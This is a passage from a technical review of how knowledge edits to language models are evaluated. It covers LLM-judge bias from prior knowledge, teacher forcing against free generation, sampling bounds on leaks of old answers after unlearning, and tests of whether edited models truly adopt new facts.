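| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 99.3% | 64.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 96.2% | 99.0% | 70.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 92.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o's most common error is rejecting replies that match the reference. If an edit worked 90% of the time, a judge with GPT-4o's error rates would report a success rate of about 64% when the new answers were plausible and 25% when they were random.

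Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-3-4B-think more often make the opposite error, accepting the old answer when the reference gives a different one. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected only 23.1% of the old answers and Qwen-3-4B-think 24.0%. At Qwen-3-4B-think's error rates on that data, an edit that worked 10% of the time would score 78%, and one that worked 90% of the time would score 91%. A judge's knowledge can therefore raise an edit's score as well as lower it, so the true success rate may be lower than the reported one.

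The errors can also change which editing method scores higher. For out-of-scope queries, the reference is the original, true answer, so it usually matches the judge's prior knowledge. Suppose one method succeeds on 95% of in-scope queries and preserves 70% of out-of-scope answers, while a second succeeds on 70% and preserves 90%. The first has the higher average, 82.5% to 80%. With GPT-4o's error rates for plausible swaps on NQ-Open, the first would score 67.2% and the second 68.1%.

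### Why it happens, and which prompts help

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the judge's own knowledge, and several of their results fit that explanation. Swapping in a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one. Questions about fast-changing facts caused smaller losses than questions about permanent ones, perhaps because the judge's knowledge of changing facts is weaker. Lee and colleagues also read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly until they asked it to reason step by step. In all 50, its written reasoning used outside knowledge in place of the reference. When the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o wrote that the reply repeated "the incorrect entity" and marked it wrong.

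Another of their tests is less convincing than it looks. They picked questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference, which they take as proof that judges can follow instructions when nothing conflicts. But on these questions the original reference conflicts with the judge's answer, so a judge that always favoured its own knowledge should have done worse with the original. The near-equal scores suggest that the judge's knowledge was weak on these questions, or that the two answers were close in meaning, like "separationism" and "secularism" in their example.

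They tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four datasets, the loss of accuracy after a swap was as follows:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 points | 14 points |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 24 | 12 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34 | 16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39 | 8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several samples | 41 | 6 |

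The explicit order stated that the reference might differ from the judge's own knowledge and must not be overridden. This was the only change that helped on every dataset with both kinds of swap. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but hurt with random swaps on three of the four datasets. The explicit order is therefore safer for an edit set that may contain both plausible and absurd new answers. Switching to a better judge helps far more than any of these prompts. The choice of standard prompt also matters. GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random swaps rose from 48.7 points to 74.3 with a grading prompt from the earlier question-answering work of Kamalloo and colleagues.

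### Whether entailment models share the fault

SE tests only entailment, so the real-world truth of a fact should not matter, but large language models given the same task do not fully ignore it. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) first had each model label each hypothesis as true or not, which the paper calls attestation, and then had it judge whether a premise entailed that hypothesis. The models predicted entailment more often for attested hypotheses, even after the experimenters replaced the premise with a random one that did not entail the hypothesis.

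A follow-up, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), argues that the bias does harm only when the premise is not attested. It proposes using premises that the model already treats as true, which improved two models' results on a difficult inference dataset. This does not help with a counterfactual edit, because a successful reply is false by design. If an NLI model had this bias, it would be less likely to judge that a reply of "Europe" entails the new fact, and more likely to judge that a refusal entails the old one. Under SE, each of those mistakes lowers the score by half a point.

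Both papers tested general language models, not the small ALBERT classifier behind SE. Researchers have measured a different shortcut in that classifier's training data. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three labels. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) concludes that a model can do well on such a dataset without working out whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The clues that Gururangan and colleagues found are in the wording, such as negation and vagueness. SE's two hypotheses differ only in the answer, so these clues should affect both about equally.

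A classifier trained on FEVER could learn to judge claims by their familiarity, although this is conjecture. FEVER takes its evidence from real Wikipedia articles, so claims the evidence supports are generally true and claims it refutes are generally false. A classifier that learned facts in earlier training could label many of these pairs correctly by recognising true claims, without reading the evidence.

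Song and colleagues' results limit how much this can matter. IKE's replies to simple CounterFact queries scored 93.2% on SE, which is possible only if the classifier found the false new fact entailed in at least 86.4% of them. GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the matching replies in the plausible swaps on NQ-Open. The two figures come from different questions and different kinds of reply, but they don't suggest that SE's classifier is worse than GPT-4o. An evaluator could easily test the classifier directly by pairing a refusal with the old fact for every edit and counting how often it reports entailment, which should be zero times.

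### Real corrections

The errors described so far come from edits that replace a true answer with a false one. An edit that corrects an outdated model is different, because a newer judge may already know the new answer. The bias then depends on which answer the judge learned, and not on whether the edit is true:

| Answer the judge learned | Typical case | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The old one | A counterfactual edit, or a real change after the judge's training ended | Rejecting successes or accepting failures |
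| The new one | A newer judge grading the correction of an older model | Accepting incomplete replies |
| Neither | A subject too obscure for the judge to know | Little bias |

The swapped-reference experiments support the first row, and the smaller losses with obscure people and fast-changing facts are consistent with the third. The second row is conjecture. Suppose an edit updates Lionel Messi's club to Inter Miami, and the edited model replies only that he now plays in the United States. A judge that already knows his new club may fill in the missing name and accept the reply. Lee and colleagues' experiment could not show this effect because the replies always stated an answer outright.

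A team that tests a method on counterfactual edits and then uses it for real corrections could therefore see its scores rise even though the method works no better. Scores can instead fall when the facts are very recent. A judge trained before Messi's move has learned "Paris Saint-Germain" and may mark the correction as an error.

### Reports of high agreement

Some editing papers report that people almost always agreed with their judge. *SAKE* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) edits how audio models classify sounds, for instance so that a model labels a frog's call as a dog's. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply matched the reference, and people agreed with 98.57% of its verdicts on 210 samples. On another 210 samples, it judged whether each reply was consistent with the one before the edit, and people agreed with 97.62% of its verdicts.

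These samples can hardly have contained the conflict that Lee and colleagues studied. The printed prompt gives the judge the question, the reference and the reply, but no audio. If the question is which animal made the sound and the reference is "dog", the judge cannot tell that the clip was of a frog. The questions were also multiple-choice, which makes it easier to tell which answer a reply gives. The 98.57% shows that GPT-5 mini can match a reply to a reference when it has no reason to doubt the reference, but the figure is weak evidence of how the same judge would grade an edit to a well-known fact.

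This suggests that, for text, an evaluator could replace "Howard Glacier" with "Glacier X" in both the question and the reply so that the judge would not recognise the glacier. Long replies would need careful editing, since details such as "the Antarctic Peninsula" would also identify it. The judge would also no longer notice if the reply had switched to a different subject with the same name.

The validation by Ye and colleagues is more relevant, because every edit in their test set is counterfactual. Human raters scored 100 replies on the same rubric as the judge, and their factuality scores correlated with the judge's at 0.884. The averages were also close, at 3.21 for the judge and 3.17 for the raters. A judge that rejected successes as often as GPT-4o did would have had a much lower average. If every score had been either 0 or 5, a correlation of 0.884 would mean that the judge and the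 raters gave opposite scores to about five of the 100 replies.

So a judge can grade false facts well. DeepSeek V4 Flash may be better at this than GPT-4o, or the rubric may have helped, because the judge had to check whether the reply uses the new fact and had instructions for scoring the old one. Separating these explanations would require testing the same judge with both kinds of prompt.

### Grading answers that are already known

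An evaluator can check a judge for this problem with little effort by having it grade replies whose correct verdicts are already known. The test follows Lee and colleagues' four pairings. For each of about 100 edits from the actual test set, the evaluator writes one reply that gives the new answer and one that gives the old answer. The judge grades both replies against the new answer, then against the old one. If it makes mistakes only when the new answer is the reference, its own knowledge is the likely cause. If it makes mistakes with both references, it is too strict or too lenient in general.

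That comes to 400 short gradings, which cost little and need no human labelling. A few harder replies are worth adding for each edit, such as a refusal, a reply that gives the new answer and then takes it back, and "It is in Europe, not Antarctica". If the judge accepts all 100 known successes, its true rate of wrong rejections is probably below about 4%. The sample should include the most famous subjects in the test set, where a conflict is most likely.

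Replies from the unedited model can often serve as known failures, so none need to be written. Before the edit, a model hardly ever gives a counterfactual new answer, so a judge that accepts one of its replies is almost always wrong. In Li and colleagues' CounterFact tests, GPT-4.1 accepted only 0.6% of the replies from unedited Llama-3-8B and 1.0% of those from unedited Qwen2.5-7B. With their prompt, GPT-4.1 evidently seldom mistakes an old answer for the new one.

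Those figures don't measure how often a grader rejects successful replies, which is the more common error for GPT-4.1. After editing with EtCon, 67.1% of the Llama model's replies passed. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 19.3% of successes, as it did with plausible swaps on NQ-Open, the true rate would be about 83%. The prompt and questions were different, so 83% is only an illustration, but testing the grader on 100 handwritten successes would have shown whether so large a correction was needed.

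Handwritten replies are tidier than real ones, so the check gives a lower limit on the judge's errors. If the judge fails, the evaluator should find a better prompt or a different model that passes before grading the edits. Even if the judge passes, the evaluator should still compare its grades with human labels on real replies, because it may misread hedged or rambling answers for reasons unrelated to what it knows. The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the provider changes the model behind the judge.

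## How generation settings change the score

Containment checks, NLI models and LLM judges all score a finished reply, but that reply depends on the generation settings the evaluator chose. With an open model, an evaluator can see how much this matters by scoring the same edit twice, once using the model's probabilities and once from text alone.

### One early error in a three-token answer

The usual test of an edited open model uses teacher forcing. The evaluator has the model predict each token of the new answer, then supplies the correct token before the next prediction, even if the model got it wrong. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, as it does in ordinary use.

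Suppose an edit moves a town from Fiji to Papua New Guinea, and each word of the new answer is one token. The edit fails, so the model still begins with "Fiji":

| Step | Teacher forcing: answer so far | Prediction | Free generation: answer so far | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Fiji (wrong) | (nothing) | Fiji |
| 2 | Papua | New (right) | Fiji | is |
| 3 | Papua New | Guinea (right) | Fiji is | an |

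Under teacher forcing, this edit scores 67%, or two tokens out of three, even though it had no effect. The model is given "Papua" and would follow it with "New Guinea" whatever the question. In free generation, the model gets the first token wrong, continues from that error, and scores zero.

If a model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, it will produce the same tokens when it generates freely from the same prompt with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token). With greedy decoding, the two scores can differ only if the model gets a token wrong, or if the prompt, output length or grading also changes.

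### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the gap in practice in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4 identified each question's subject and wrote a rephrased version, and the out-of-scope questions came from zsRE. QAEdit's edits insert the dataset's own answer, unlike CounterFact's. They were tested only on questions that the unedited model had got wrong.

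One study compared two complete evaluations. The usual one gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the expected answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic one adds "Please answer the question" before the question and lets the model write freely until it reaches a stopping point, such as a full stop, a line break or an end marker. GPT-4o mini then judges the answer.

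The six editing methods included ROME, MEMIT and MEND. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model on the words of the new answer, while GRACE and WISE keep edits in an added memory. In the first test, on Llama-2-7b-chat, the two evaluations gave these success rates for the same edits:

| Method | Customary | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
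| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| Mean | 96.8% | 38.5% |

WISE comes second in one column and fifth in the other, so the customary evaluation got the order wrong as well as the level.

The drop in scores is not mainly due to the new benchmark, QAEdit, because scores also fell on zsRE and CounterFact. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on those two datasets, and with Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Average scores under the customary evaluation were about 96% on all three datasets. Under the realistic evaluation, they were 43.8% on zsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit.

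All these figures come from models with a single edit. After 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average score on QAEdit under realistic evaluation was 9.3%, and most of that came from FT-M, which scored 40.5%.

### Four settings, changed one at a time

To find out which settings mattered, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. They left out MEND, which does not work with this model. Their results fit together into a sequence in which each row keeps the changes above it and makes one more:

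| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (customary evaluation) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add the instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Switch to free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Use a judge instead of token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the output run to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

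For every method except GRACE, the last step lowers the score the most. GRACE loses most of its score once the prompt includes the instruction, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its weak generalization. With that prompt, it still scores 41.2% under teacher forcing, but only 3.6% under free generation.

The drop in score from each change in settings depends on the order in which the changes are made. With the bare question as the prompt, switching to free generation leaves FT-M's score unchanged and lowers ROME's by 1.8 points and GRACE's by 0.2. Only WISE drops much, from 90.8% to 76.5%. Teacher forcing therefore distorts the scores little when the test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, but much more when the wording changes.

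### A right answer followed by something else

Truncation has an even larger effect with the bare question. These are the judge's verdicts on freely generated output, first cut at the length of the expected answer and then left whole:

| Method | Cut | Whole | Right answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 20.2% | 80% |
| ROME | 95.4% | 47.8% | 50% |
| MEMIT | 88.6% | 46.1% | 48% |
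| GRACE | 99.2% | 30.1% | 70% |
| WISE | 70.0% | 4.6% | 93% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of right answers that the judge no longer accepted once it was also given the text that followed. Some models repeated the answer, such as one that wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Others gave the right answer and then added an error, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", where the expected answer was "April 1st".

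A containment check accepts both replies because they contain the new answer. Both would also get full marks on TE unless they included the old answer too. So an evaluator who replaces teacher forcing with free generation and a string search removes one source of inflated scores but not this one.

The judge may be too strict with such replies, however. Its prompt lists a repeated answer as an example of an incorrect one, so it marks "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" wrong. The repetition is a flaw, but the reply does state the new fact. The expected answers are also very short. If the judge has only "April 1st" to compare with a whole sentence, it can't check the other claims against the reference and may rely on its own knowledge. It could then mark a long reply wrong because of a harmless detail. Yang and colleagues report that people agreed with the judge more than with exact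 matching, but the judge could still be biased against long replies.

Some of the models might have kept generating text after the answer even without an edit. Mistral-7b is a base model, trained to continue text rather than answer questions, and Llama-3-8b appears to be one too. The instruction lowered every score when the output was truncated, but it raised the whole-output scores for every method except GRACE. FT-M went from 20.2% to 52.8%, presumably because the question-and-answer format helped the model to stop. A fair comparison would also measure how often the unedited model correctly answers a question about a fact it already had, then spoils the answer by continuing.

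The realistic evaluation can also be too lenient, because it stops at the first full stop. "Europe. The glacier lies near the Antarctic coast" would pass, even though a user would see both sentences. The clearest solution is to report two rates, one for replies that begin with the new answer and one for replies that are acceptable as a whole. The difference between them shows how often replies go wrong after a correct start.

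### Divided practice in 2026

Researchers have known about these problems since 2025, when *ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) added text-level measures to the usual token-level ones and found that every editing method it tested had trouble with them. But the field has not settled on a replacement for teacher forcing.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (*KLOD*, August 2026) cited the criticism by Yang and colleagues but still used teacher-forced token accuracy as their main measure. Their method fine-tunes a model on the new answer while holding the probabilities of other tokens steady. In an appendix, they also tested free generation on 500 CounterFact cases after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They cut each reply at the first full stop or line break and required the text before it to match the new answer, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation.

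KLOD scored 99.7% under teacher forcing and 99.6% in free generation. LocFT-BF, another fine-tuning method, scored 99.8% on both. AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions meant to leave other facts alone, fell from 80.3% to 66.6%. Free generation therefore showed which of the high scores were real. The strict matching rule would have rejected a repeated answer, so the models edited with KLOD and LocFT-BF must have stopped after giving the answer.

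A month later, Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made free generation a core metric. Their method, GLIME, also trains on examples of good and bad replies so that a long series of edits does not ruin the model's writing. These are the success rates on a corrected version of MQuAKE after all the edits:

| Model and method | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
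|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% |

On the Qwen model, AlphaEdit wins under teacher forcing but loses badly in free generation. The free-generation test also put the prompts into a chat format, which probably accounts for part of the loss because the original prompts are unfinished sentences such as "jazz was created in the country of". An edit should normally work best in its original wording, but in free generation AlphaEdit did better on rephrased prompts, which are proper questions, scoring 38.9%.

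Jung and colleagues let the edited model generate freely for up to 16 tokens and checked whether the reply contained the target answer. This check can pass a reply that only repeats the answer. For example, after an edit that made the film director Frank R. Strayer a Canadian, the model edited with WISE passed by replying "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada". When GPT-4o judged the replies instead, GLIME's score on the Llama model fell from 83.0% to 77.5%.

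Both papers also show that a model can have a teacher-forced score above zero before any editing. Jung and colleagues report that unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.1% on the new answers in zsRE. Jeong and colleagues report 26.0% for unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE, but only 0.9% on CounterFact. A teacher-forced score of 40% on zsRE may therefore reflect very little effect from editing, so papers that report teacher-forced scores should also give the unedited model's score.

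### Out-of-scope scores that barely move

Teacher forcing also distorts the out-of-scope scores. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 out-of-scope queries from zsRE. GPT-5 nano judged that about 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset's answers. For the other 67%, the test would check whether the edit had preserved an answer that the unedited model had not produced.

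The model's teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on the queries it answered correctly and 37.6% on those it got wrong. These scores are too close for the measure to show whether an edit has destroyed the model's knowledge of an answer. The later tokens of an answer often follow from the earlier ones, as with Papua New Guinea. When Liu and colleagues required every token to be right, the model scored 0.5% even on the queries it answered correctly, because it worded its answers differently from the reference answers.

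They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the setting that controls how strongly it protects other facts, from 100 times its usual value to a hundredth of it. They compared the usual scores with a simpler measure, the share of out-of-scope queries for which the most probable next token stayed the same:

| Protection | CounterFact: neighbourhood score | CounterFact: same next token | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: same next token |
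|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| Strongest | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| Usual | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| Weakest | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

The neighbourhood score changed by less than three points, although the model's top prediction changed for about a quarter of the queries. On zsRE, the edited models scored higher than the unedited one, which should not happen if the score measures preservation.

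Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets. Under the usual out-of-scope scores, the rankings on the two datasets were almost unrelated, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.10. Under their own measures, which compare the model's probabilities before and after the edit, tau averaged 0.82. This agreement is better evidence for the new measures than the table, because any measure of drift should follow MEMIT's protection setting, which directly limits how far the model can drift. A weakness of the new measures is that they look only at the first token after the query, so they count a reply that now starts with "It" instead of "The" as changed.

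The new measures need logits, but an evaluator with only text can apply the same principle by comparing each reply with the model's reply from before the edit. SE's out-of-scope formula already does this. Jeong and colleagues omitted free-generation results for out-of-scope queries from their appendix because their main score compares the model before and after editing, and checking replies against the dataset's answers would have measured something different. Comparing the meaning of the replies from before and after the edit would have avoided that problem. The evaluator also needs to know how often two replies from the unedited model to the same query disagree, since only disagreement above that rate points to the edit.

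### Sampling in place of probabilities

An evaluator who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate some of them by asking the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation, and counting the answers. This works because most systems choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, adjusted by a setting called temperature. If the model gives "Europe" a probability of 0.45 and "Antarctica" 0.30, about 6 of 20 replies would say "Antarctica" at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce "Europe" every time.

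The count of old answers needs a confidence interval. If 6 of 20 replies give the old answer, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If 90 of 300 replies do, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to 25–36%.

The most important case is the one in which the old answer never appears. If each reply has a probability $p$ of giving the old answer, then $n$ independent replies all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

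$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 replies, this gives 13.9%. For 300, it gives 1.0%. A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of replies.

| Replies | Upper bound if none gives the old answer | Upper bound if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) gives the general formula. If $s$ of $n$ replies contain the unwanted answer, the upper bound on the probability of that answer is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s$.

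If none of 20 test replies gives the old price, a company's assistant could still give it nearly 1,400 times when answering 10,000 questions about the changed price. With 300 such replies, the limit is about 100.

The share of replies with the new answer minus the share with the old one is a rough substitute for the efficacy magnitude. Its advantage is that it counts an answer in any wording the grader recognises, whereas the efficacy magnitude uses the probability of one exact string. But sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million without an impractical number of replies. And if the grader wrongly finds the old answer in 2% of replies, 300 replies will produce about six false alarms, so a person should read every reply it flags.

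The bound holds only for one wording of one question, at the settings used. Many systems apply top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the model in the example could only say "Europe", and even a thousand replies would not reveal that it gives "Antarctica" a probability of 0.30. Clean replies, however many, also cannot rule out surface compliance, in which the model gives the new answer freely but does not choose it over the old one.

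### What one greedy answer hides

Researchers have tested repeated sampling most thoroughly in unlearning, which tries to make a model forget certain facts without replacing them. As with editing, evaluators need to know whether the model can still give the old answer.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a fact as leaked if the reply contained its keyword. Judging by its greedy answers, the model seemed to have lost the knowledge, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. A high bound doesn't by itself show a leak, since 20 replies without the keyword still give a bound of 13.9%. In some other tests, they drew 1,024 replies per question, and with that many the bound exceeds 10% only if about 8% or more of the replies contain the keyword.

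Another test used TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, whom a model can't have learned about elsewhere. For two of the unlearning methods, the greedy score matched the average score over sampled replies. In those cases, the greedy answer was a fair guide to the typical reply, but it didn't show how much the replies varied.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks build up when someone keeps asking. They drew 200 replies per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ replies would leak. If $c$ of $n$ replies leak, that chance is

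$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 200 replies contain the old answer, a user who asks 20 times has a 19% chance of seeing it.

They applied this to a small Llama model and TOFU, using an NLI model to decide whether a reply entailed the forgotten fact. NPO is an unlearning method that trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers. The last row is a control, a model trained without the facts in question:

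| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but their control makes this conclusion look too strong. A model that never saw the facts appeared to leak 62.2% of them within 128 replies, more than BLUR-NPO did. It must have guessed them, or the NLI model must have accepted wrong replies. Another of their examples shows how easily a guess can succeed. Asked which bus route would replace route 666, a model that had never seen the news article containing the answer produced the correct number, 669, within 64 attempts.

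NPO's results suggest that some questions leak often and others hardly ever. If every question had a 20.6% chance of leaking with each reply, about 97% would have leaked within 16 replies, but only 55.8% did. Evaluators of knowledge edits should therefore report how often the old answer appears for each question, as well as the average.

The effect of drawing more replies depended on the top-p threshold. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set it to 0.2 on TOFU, leaks stayed almost constant however many replies they drew, even at a high temperature. When they raised it to 1, leaks increased with the number of replies, even at a low temperature.

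An evaluator of a commercial model can't train a control model that never learned the old fact. A simpler comparison is to count other wrong answers of the same kind. For example, 4% of an edited model's 300 replies might place Howard Glacier in Antarctica, the old answer. If another 4% place it in Asia, the model may just be guessing continents. If none do, the old fact has probably survived the edit.

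## Whether the model has adopted the fact or only repeats it

A model edited to place Howard Glacier in Europe may do so in 300 out of 300 replies and still treat it as Antarctic when asked in a different way. To test whether edited models have adopted a new fact, researchers have offered them both the old and the new answer, told them the new fact was false, asked about its consequences, and argued against it.

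### Choosing between the old and new answers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, turn each edit into a multiple-choice question. The model must reply with A for the old answer or B for the new one. A second version adds C for "uncertain". They call it surface compliance when the model writes the new answer in free generation, without teacher forcing, but does not choose it in the multiple-choice question.

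They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of AlphaEdit (from the previous section), RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train a network that predicts the weight changes, while UltraEdit needs no such training. The new answers are the ones given in the dataset, so the edits mostly correct the model's mistakes. For example, one edit changes the model's answer for who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene from Aubert to John Russell Hind.

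| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | Not reported |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 2.95 |

With RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer for 72.5% of the edits but chose it for only 41.9%, so at least 30.6% must be surface compliance. For UltraEdit the minimum is 21.2%. AlphaEdit's two rates are almost equal, but they may cover different edits, so up to 20.6% of its edits could still be surface compliance. The unedited model already chose the new answer in 33.7% of cases. UltraEdit raised that rate by only 3.6 points, although it raised the rate of writing the new answer by 40.4.

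The rates for choosing the new answer probably come from the version with two options, although Gu and colleagues do not label them. They write elsewhere that RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model and "uncertain" much more often, but in these figures both chose the new answer more often than the unedited model. In a separate check, the unedited model chose the new answer about 40% of the time with two options and about 50% with three, and its 33.7% here is closer to the two-option rate.

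That check also shows a weakness in the test. Adding an "uncertain" option raised the unedited model's rate of choosing the new answer by 9 to 13 points, depending on the order of the answers, when it should not have raised it at all. This increase is far larger than UltraEdit's whole gain.

The last column of the table is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, averaged over the edits. RLEdit's margin of 8.17 means the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, but the model still chose it less than half the time. So even an evaluator who can read the probabilities could mistake surface compliance for success. Without a figure for the unedited model, it is unclear how much of the margin comes from the edit, since a long old answer would have a low probability even without it.

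A preference for one letter could explain some of these results. The printed template always lists the new answer as B, so an edited model that favoured B would seem to have adopted the new facts, and one that favoured A would seem to have rejected them. Gu and colleagues swapped the order only for the unedited model, whose average changed by at most slightly more than two points. An evaluator can remove most of this doubt by asking each question in both orders and counting an edit only if the model chooses the new answer both times. A model that always replied "B" would score zero, and one that picked letters at random would score 25%.

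Editing may also have damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, in which case a low score would be weak evidence that the model hadn't adopted the fact. General damage is unlikely to be the main explanation, because AlphaEdit markedly lowered the model's results on standard benchmarks and still had by far the highest score here. Multiple-choice questions about unedited facts would test this more directly.

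The choice also depends on the surrounding text. When Gu and colleagues put an irrelevant passage before the question, the unedited model's rate fell from 33.7% to 17.6% and RLEdit's from 41.9% to 21.9%. With a passage supporting the old answer, RLEdit's rate fell to 15.9%.

They then edited the same facts to false answers, and finally back to the answers from the first round. After the second round, the models chose the false answers 56.6% of the time with AlphaEdit but only about 8% with the other two methods. After the third round, they chose the first-round answers 56.8% of the time with AlphaEdit, down from 79.4%, and 27.8% with RLEdit, which was below the unedited model's rate. A company that changes the same price several times should therefore repeat the test after every change.

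### Denials and true-or-false questions

If an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried such negated prompts on nine editing methods. They also told the edited models to act as strict fact-checkers and label each new fact true or false. These are the results for MEMIT after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

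| Dataset | Llama: new answer, normal prompt | Llama: new answer, negated prompt | Llama: new fact called true | Qwen: new answer, normal prompt | Qwen: new answer, negated prompt | Qwen: new fact called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
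| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

On the first three datasets, the edited models often gave the new answer even when the prompt denied it. Liu and colleagues report that Llama, edited with each of the nine methods, gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts in the fourth dataset, WikiCounterfact. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

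The negated prompts also need a comparison with the unedited model, which the paper does not report. Language models can mishandle negation without any editing, so an unedited model might complete the same sentence with "French". An evaluator could find out how much of the failure comes from the edit by giving the unedited model negated prompts about facts it already knows. Chat models seldom just continue an unfinished sentence, so a question such as "Is it correct that Howard Glacier is not in Europe?" is more practical for a commercial model.

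The reverse experiment is more convincing. Liu and colleagues edited the model with a negated sentence, such as one stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, and then gave it the normal prompt. With MEMIT and Llama, the model gave the answer that the edit had denied for 81.5% of the CounterFact edits. The prompt contained no negation, so trouble reading negated questions can't explain this result. The edit seems to have linked the subject to the answer regardless of what the sentence said about them.

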